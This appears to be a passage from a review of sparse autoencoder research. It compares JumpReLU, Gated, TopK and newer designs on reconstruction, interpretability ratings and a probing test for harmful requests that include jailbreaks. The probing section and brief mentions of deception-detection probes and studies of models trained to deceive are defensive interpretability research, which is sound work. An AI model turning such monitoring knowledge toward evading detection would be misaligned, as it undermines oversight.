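They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. The penalty for a feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens is then proportional to p + p²/s, where s sets the frequency at which the squared term takes over. With s = 0.1, the penalty is 3 for the feature that fires on half of tokens and 0.55 for the 50 rarer features together. A frequency is an average of step functions over a batch, so the same straight-through estimator can train the thresholds on this penalty.

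On layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely removed the very frequent features and left the rest of the frequency distribution much the same. Reconstruction at a given L0 got slightly worse but still compared favourably with Gated and TopK SAEs. The 2024 paper had raised the possibility that removing these features would bring JumpReLU's reconstruction back towards that of Gated SAEs, but at this one layer JumpReLU kept an advantage without them.

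Smith and colleagues were still unsure whether the change was an improvement. The penalty might break one obscure, frequent feature into several rarer ones that are just as obscure, or the frequent features might represent something real. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), including Rajamanoharan, argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that they do represent something real. A workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that most of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. Training from a different random start gave different frequent features, but they occupied much the same subspace.

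Such a pair looks like one signed quantity split in two, which the sign-aware Gated SAE was meant to avoid. If this reading is right, the frequent features track something in the language model, even if the directions an SAE learns for them are partly arbitrary.

DeepMind's next release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), kept JumpReLU for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Training used one penalty to reach a target L0 and another to discourage features that fire often. At an aggressive setting, no feature fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. Lieberum was a co-author, and the project adapted training code that he and Varma had designed. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release on December 19, about nine months after the team had cut back on basic SAE research. By then the team was treating JumpReLU mostly as a finished tool,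 and McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE architectures.

### Anthropic's recipe, and Alibaba's

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a different way to train the same activation function. Instead of L0, Anthropic penalises tanh(4 × strength) for each feature, where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The penalty is 0.38 for a feature of strength 0.1, 0.999 for one of strength 1, and almost the same for one of strength 2. Because each strong feature adds about 1 regardless of its exact strength, the penalty should cause little shrinkage. For weak features it still rises with strength, so it can train the encoder as well as the thresholds. Anthropic also added a small penalty on features that don't fire, which greatly reduced the number of dead features.

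Anthropic also lets the straight-through estimator train all of the SAE's parameters. The DeepMind team had tried that and found that it worked less well than using it only for the thresholds. The two recipes differ in too many other ways to tell which choice is better. For example, Anthropic uses a window of width 2 and rescales activations to an average length of √n, where n is the number of values in the activation. For n = 2,500, its window is very roughly 40 times as wide as DeepMind's, relative to the size of the activations. Anthropic published no benchmarks with the recipe and said it had not tested every choice extensively.

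A 2025 post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, gives some evidence that the change helps. Its author, who wrote it during the MATS research training programme, found that with DeepMind's recipe, L0 barely responded to the penalty for the first billion or more tokens, and training took about 2 billion. The recipe never worked in the author's toy models. Anthropic's version worked in both settings, and L0 responded to the penalty straight away. According to the post, most practitioners had chosen BatchTopK over JumpReLU. BatchTopK is a TopK variant that applies one threshold to all features and is much easier to train.

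This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with how the estimator works, because few scores in each batch can move a threshold when the window is very narrow. DeepMind trained for 8 billion tokens in its comparison, so a slow first billion would not have been much of an obstacle, but it would be for a small group with a limited budget.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, Alibaba researchers He, Wang and colleagues (2026) stayed close to DeepMind's original method. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with DeepMind's window of 0.001 and a target L0. They covered every layer and three sites in the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the residual stream of layers 0 to 8 in the 8B model. In June 2026 they promised to release the code and weights "in the coming months".

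He and colleagues justify the choice by citing Gemma Scope's remark that JumpReLU is a slight Pareto improvement. Gemma Scope took that claim from the JumpReLU paper, and Gemma Scope 2 repeats it. The adoptions show that JumpReLU works at scale on several model families, but the evidence that it beats TopK still comes mainly from the original experiments on Gemma 2 9B.

### Replacing the jump with a learned curve

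JumpReLU returns any score above its threshold unchanged. This gives the best estimate of a feature's strength only if the encoder's scores are right on average at every level. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (first posted in June 2026 and since extended), Yin, Townsend and colleagues learn the shape of the activation function during training. Their function is a ratio of two polynomials, shared by all features, with negative outputs set to zero. It adds 20 parameters to the whole SAE.

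They prove that, under two assumptions, such an SAE can reconstruct better than a JumpReLU SAE with the same decoder, number of features and average L0. If that L0 is k, the squared error is lower by at least gk, up to an arbitrarily small amount, where g is a positive constant that depends on the case.

The stability assumption is that feature strengths stay bounded and that small corrections to many features don't add up to a huge change in the reconstruction. This seems mild. The theorem depends more on the assumption of "nonlinear-calibration persistence", which is that even after the best overall rescaling of the strengths, some of the remaining error is predictable from the scores, and this predictable part does not fade away. The theorem then guarantees that a shared curve exists that can correct this systematic error, but not that training will find it or that g is large enough to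 matter.

The measured gains for JumpReLU are small. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned published SAEs with the new activation. On Pythia-160M, the squared error of a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 314 fell by 5 percent. On Gemma 2 2B it fell from 0.468 to 0.464, a smaller change than the standard deviation between training runs (0.007), and the delta LM loss did not change. Some of the gain comes from the extra training. In a control on another Pythia SAE, fine-tuning with the curve frozen lowered the error from 1.34 to 1.33, and letting the curve change brought it to 1.31.

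The theorem's bound grows in proportion to k if g stays fixed, but the absolute reduction in error was roughly constant as L0 rose. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since g can differ between SAEs, but it means the bound has little predictive value. The gains were far larger for baseline SAEs, at 75 percent on Pythia-160M and 69 percent on Gemma 2 2B. In these SAEs the curve started as an ordinary ReLU, and in the Pythia example the paper plots, it developed a smooth jump near zero during training, much like the one built into JumpReLU.

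## Whether the features are interpretable and useful

A curve of fidelity against L0 does not measure whether anyone can explain an SAE's features, and an SAE can improve its curve by making them harder to explain. Suppose a language model has one direction for "animal" and another for "dog", and uses both on a token about a dog. An SAE could learn these two directions and have two active features on that token. It could instead learn one feature that points along the sum of the two and keep its "animal" feature off for dogs. The reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, but the feature a person would label "animal" fires for every animal except dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Smith and colleagues list it among the known flaws of SAEs.

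Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on synthetic data built from known features. Three of them explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. This could happen if a few strong features account for most of the variance, since an SAE could then score well by learning those without separating the rest.

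Both 2024 papers therefore include the rating studies that Lieberum worked on, in which people judged the features themselves.

### What human raters thought

For the Gated paper, five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven raters judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Half of the features came from Gated SAEs and half from baselines. The raters saw the features in random order without knowing which SAE they came from. For each feature, a rater decided whether some explanation fitted its behaviour, especially on the texts where it fired most strongly, and wrote the explanation down. The rater also marked the feature as interpretable ("Yes"), not interpretable ("No") or "Maybe".

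Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted these answers as 2, 0 and 1, then compared each Gated feature with a baseline feature that the same rater had judged from the same model, layer and site. Pairing matters because the labels are subjective and some raters seemed more generous than others.

Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, which is like moving one feature in eight up a single step, from "No" to "Maybe" or from "Maybe" to "Yes". The 90 percent confidence interval was 0 to 0.26. The p-value was 0.06 on a one-sided test, which could only find evidence in favour of Gated SAEs, and would have been about 0.12 on a two-sided test. The difference was not significant in either model alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated features are at least comparable to baseline ones, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

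Nearly all of the difference came from MLP outputs, where Gated features scored 0.40 higher (interval 0.18 to 0.63). The difference was 0.05 on attention outputs and −0.07 in the residual stream. The MLP result has a p-value of 0.003, so it would remain significant after correcting for testing three sites. The residual stream result is more surprising, because at layer 20 of Gemma-7B the Gated SAE needed fewer than half as many active features there as the baseline did. This suggests that a sparser decomposition isn't automatically easier to explain, but the interval is wide (−0.28 to 0.12), so a small improvement is still possible.

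The raters didn't know which design each feature came from, but a debugging problem meant that they judged Gemma's attention features separately and so knew which site those came from. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the raters as experts and thank Nicolas Sonnerat, a co-author of the later JumpReLU paper, for help with labelling features. At least some of the raters may therefore have been colleagues, who could find patterns that an outsider would miss.

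The JumpReLU study used much the same method but a harder test. Raters saw examples from a feature's whole range of activation strengths and judged whether it was mostly monosemantic, meaning it responds to one thing. The full range matters because many features seem to respond to one thing in their strongest examples but not in their weak ones.

The study covered Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at three sites in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each combination, the team chose the SAEs with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, 81 in all. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, giving 405 ratings. The three designs had similar distributions of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" ratings.

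Each design received only 135 ratings, so similar results don't show that the designs are equal. If 60 percent of a design's ratings were "Yes", the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 8 percentage points either way, so a 10-point gap between two designs could easily have gone undetected.

The random sample of 135 features also had less than a one in ten chance of including any of JumpReLU's very frequently active features, because there are so few of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report separately that these features tend to be less interpretable, although their interpretability improves as the SAE gets sparser.

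### Having a language model explain the features

Human ratings are slow, so Lieberum and Sonnerat's automated pipeline used Gemini Flash, one of Google's smaller language models. Gemini Flash read texts on which a feature fired at different strengths, rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to predict the feature's strength on every token of the same texts, without seeing the true values. The score was the correlation between predicted and true strengths. The team scored 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs.

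JumpReLU features scored slightly higher on average than Gated ones. TopK's place is unclear because the sentence that gives the ranking breaks off in every version of the paper. It seems meant to report a further improvement from JumpReLU to TopK, but the paper never states this. The order of the averages matters little, since scores varied far more between features of the same design than between designs, and the comparison pooled SAEs with very different levels of sparsity.

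The team also scored an untrained JumpReLU SAE with random weights. Its features did much worse than trained ones, but their average score was clearly above zero, probably because similar texts produce similar activations, so even a random direction picks out text with something in common. A positive score alone is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found anything real, and trained SAEs should be judged by how far they score above the random one. That margin is hard to judge from the pooled averages, because the random SAE covered only the residual stream at layer 20, where trained SAEs also seemed to score worst.

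Another problem is that the scores are likely to be too high, because the same texts were used for explanation and prediction. Suppose a feature fires on "Paris" in one text and "Lyon" in another. The explanation "the words Paris and Lyon" would predict both perfectly, even if the feature fires on all place names or all capitalised words. Testing the explanation on new texts would reveal the mistake. The comparison between the three designs is less affected, since all three had the same advantage.

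Averaging interpretability scores over features can also mislead. In the team's March 2025 post, Callum McDougall gives an extreme hypothetical case of an SAE with 100,000 features, trained on activations of 4,000 numbers. Of these features, 96,000 each fire on one particular pair of adjacent words, and the other 4,000 do all the reconstruction. A random sample would look highly interpretable, since 96 percent of the features have an obvious meaning, but the features that represent the activation could be uninterpretable. McDougall proposes weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

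The post applies this to SAEs on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Without the weighting there was no clear pattern, although Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher and JumpReLU SAEs slightly lower. With it, Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0. JumpReLU SAEs trained to avoid very frequent features tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs. Their features also became more interpretable as L0 rose beyond a certain point, which Smith and colleagues could not explain.

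So JumpReLU scored higher than Gated in 2024 but lower in 2025, at least at low L0. The scoring had also changed. In 2025 the language model predicted only the highest strength in each text, and the score depended on whether it ranked the texts correctly. No design has a secure lead in interpretability if a change of method or layer can reverse the order. JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs in fidelity has been more consistent.

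### A practical test on harmful requests

Even a perfectly interpretable feature might not be useful. The JumpReLU paper concedes that its interpretability scores may not reflect how useful an SAE is, and the March 2025 post describes an attempt to measure usefulness directly. Lieberum is one of the post's eight authors but is not credited with any of the individual experiments, so the views in it are best read as the team's.

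The team wanted a task that was unrelated to interpretability and that other people cared about, but where SAEs might have an advantage. They chose to detect whether a user's request is harmful, including when it contains a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's safety training. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The SAE version takes a weighted sum of a few feature strengths instead. The team expected ordinary probes to do better on prompts like those in training. They hoped that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

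They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and kept 3,850 for the hard test, which used different sources and jailbreaks. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The hard test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question. The activations came from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and the SAEs from Gemma Scope.

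The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the hard test. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the hard test, where the team had hoped SAE probes would do well.

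Gemma Scope's SAEs may have performed worse than the linear probe because they had not been trained on the model's side of a conversation. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

Another experiment gives a clue about what went wrong. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which removes any limit on the number of features. Compared with a probe on the original activation, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the hard test. The SAE had lost information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but mattered more for the hard test. This is a reason to distrust fidelity as a guide to usefulness, since a task may depend on the small part of an activation that the reconstruction misses.

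Lost information is probably only part of the explanation. "Harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would struggle. The SAE may also represent misleading patterns as neatly as meaningful ones, in which case making a probe sparse wouldn't favor the meaningful ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, and say they are less sure in hindsight that a perfect SAE should have won.

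SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. When the team looked at which features best separated the two training sets, one seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. The team fixed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. Those fixes helped the linear probe, so its near-perfect score is partly due to SAEs.

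### Why DeepMind stepped back

The team describes the probing results as disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. Several other groups had found similar problems at about the same time. Results had been disappointing when SAEs were used to make models forget dangerous knowledge or to steer their behaviour, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

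The closest parallel is a study by Kantamneni and Engels (2025), whose co-authors included Rajamanoharan and Nanda. They compared SAE probes with simpler methods across many datasets and under difficult conditions, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE probes rarely did better. SAEs at first seemed good at exposing misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results. For example, one SAE feature predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, which revealed how many of those labels were wrong. A researcher can find such problems without an SAE by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

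*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, suggests that newer designs have improved reconstruction at a fixed sparsity, but that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. This concern applies directly to the Gated and JumpReLU papers.

Anthropic researchers, however, found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology when the probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. The DeepMind team saw little benefit from using these maximums in its own task, perhaps because Gemma already gathers the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's turn. Kantamneni and Engels found that SAE probes that used these maximums did not reliably beat a more flexible kind of probe that can also draw on the whole prompt.

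Given all this, the DeepMind team decided to pause basic SAE research. They thought SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They planned instead to compare models with each other, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and encouraged others to work on specific flaws. But they wanted less effort spent on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, the aim of the two 2024 papers.

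They pointed to Matryoshka SAEs as a more promising example. These learn a series of nested dictionaries and seem to suffer much less from feature absorption. SAEBench, a suite of eight tests that Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, supports that choice. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse on the usual measures of sparsity and fidelity but much better at keeping concepts separate. More generally, gains on the usual measures did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks.

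### The case for SAEs

One reader objected that the harmful-intent test was unfair. A linear probe learns from labels, so it is nearly ideal for finding a concept that a person has already defined. An SAE gets no labels and is supposed to find the concepts the model itself uses. The model's concept of harmful intent might overlap heavily with the human one without matching it, in which case a faithful SAE would do worse on human labels. The reader suggested a test that depends on the model's own concepts, such as predicting whether the model will refuse a request.

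This objection is a good reason not to treat the result as proof that SAEs find the wrong features. It is a weaker defense of SAEs as a practical tool, because people who monitor a model for harmful requests care about the human definition. It also doesn't explain why the activations contained a direction that worked on the hard test but the reconstructions preserved it less well.

Sam Marks, who had earlier spotted the error in the Gated paper's formula for shrinkage, defended SAEs on different grounds. Marks thought that many people had hoped SAEs would eventually produce an accurate list of everything a model represents, and that they should be disappointed. But Marks had never relied on that hope, and argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and partial interpretability should be useful already, and that SAEs can provide it.

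Marks's main example is a method called SHIFT. Suppose a classifier is meant to infer people's professions from their biographies but has learned to rely on gender, because the two are correlated in its training data. A linear probe for gender needs examples that separate gender from profession, and there may not be any. With an SAE, a person can look through the features the classifier uses and remove those that seem to be about gender, without needing any gender labels.

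The example is now somewhat weaker evidence, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepts this as a sign that the task was easier than it seemed. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the situation would arise much in practice, because the effort that goes into interpretability could go into collecting better data. Marks maintains that the argument still holds for harder cases, such as distinguishing a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its user's beliefs.

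Gated and JumpReLU SAEs let a feature jump from zero to its threshold in a single step, which improves the fidelity curve but can make it harder to trace what the feature does. To find the features that matter for a model's output, Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, a technique that adds up the effects of many small changes along a path. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned in the Gated paper that such a jump can distort that sum.
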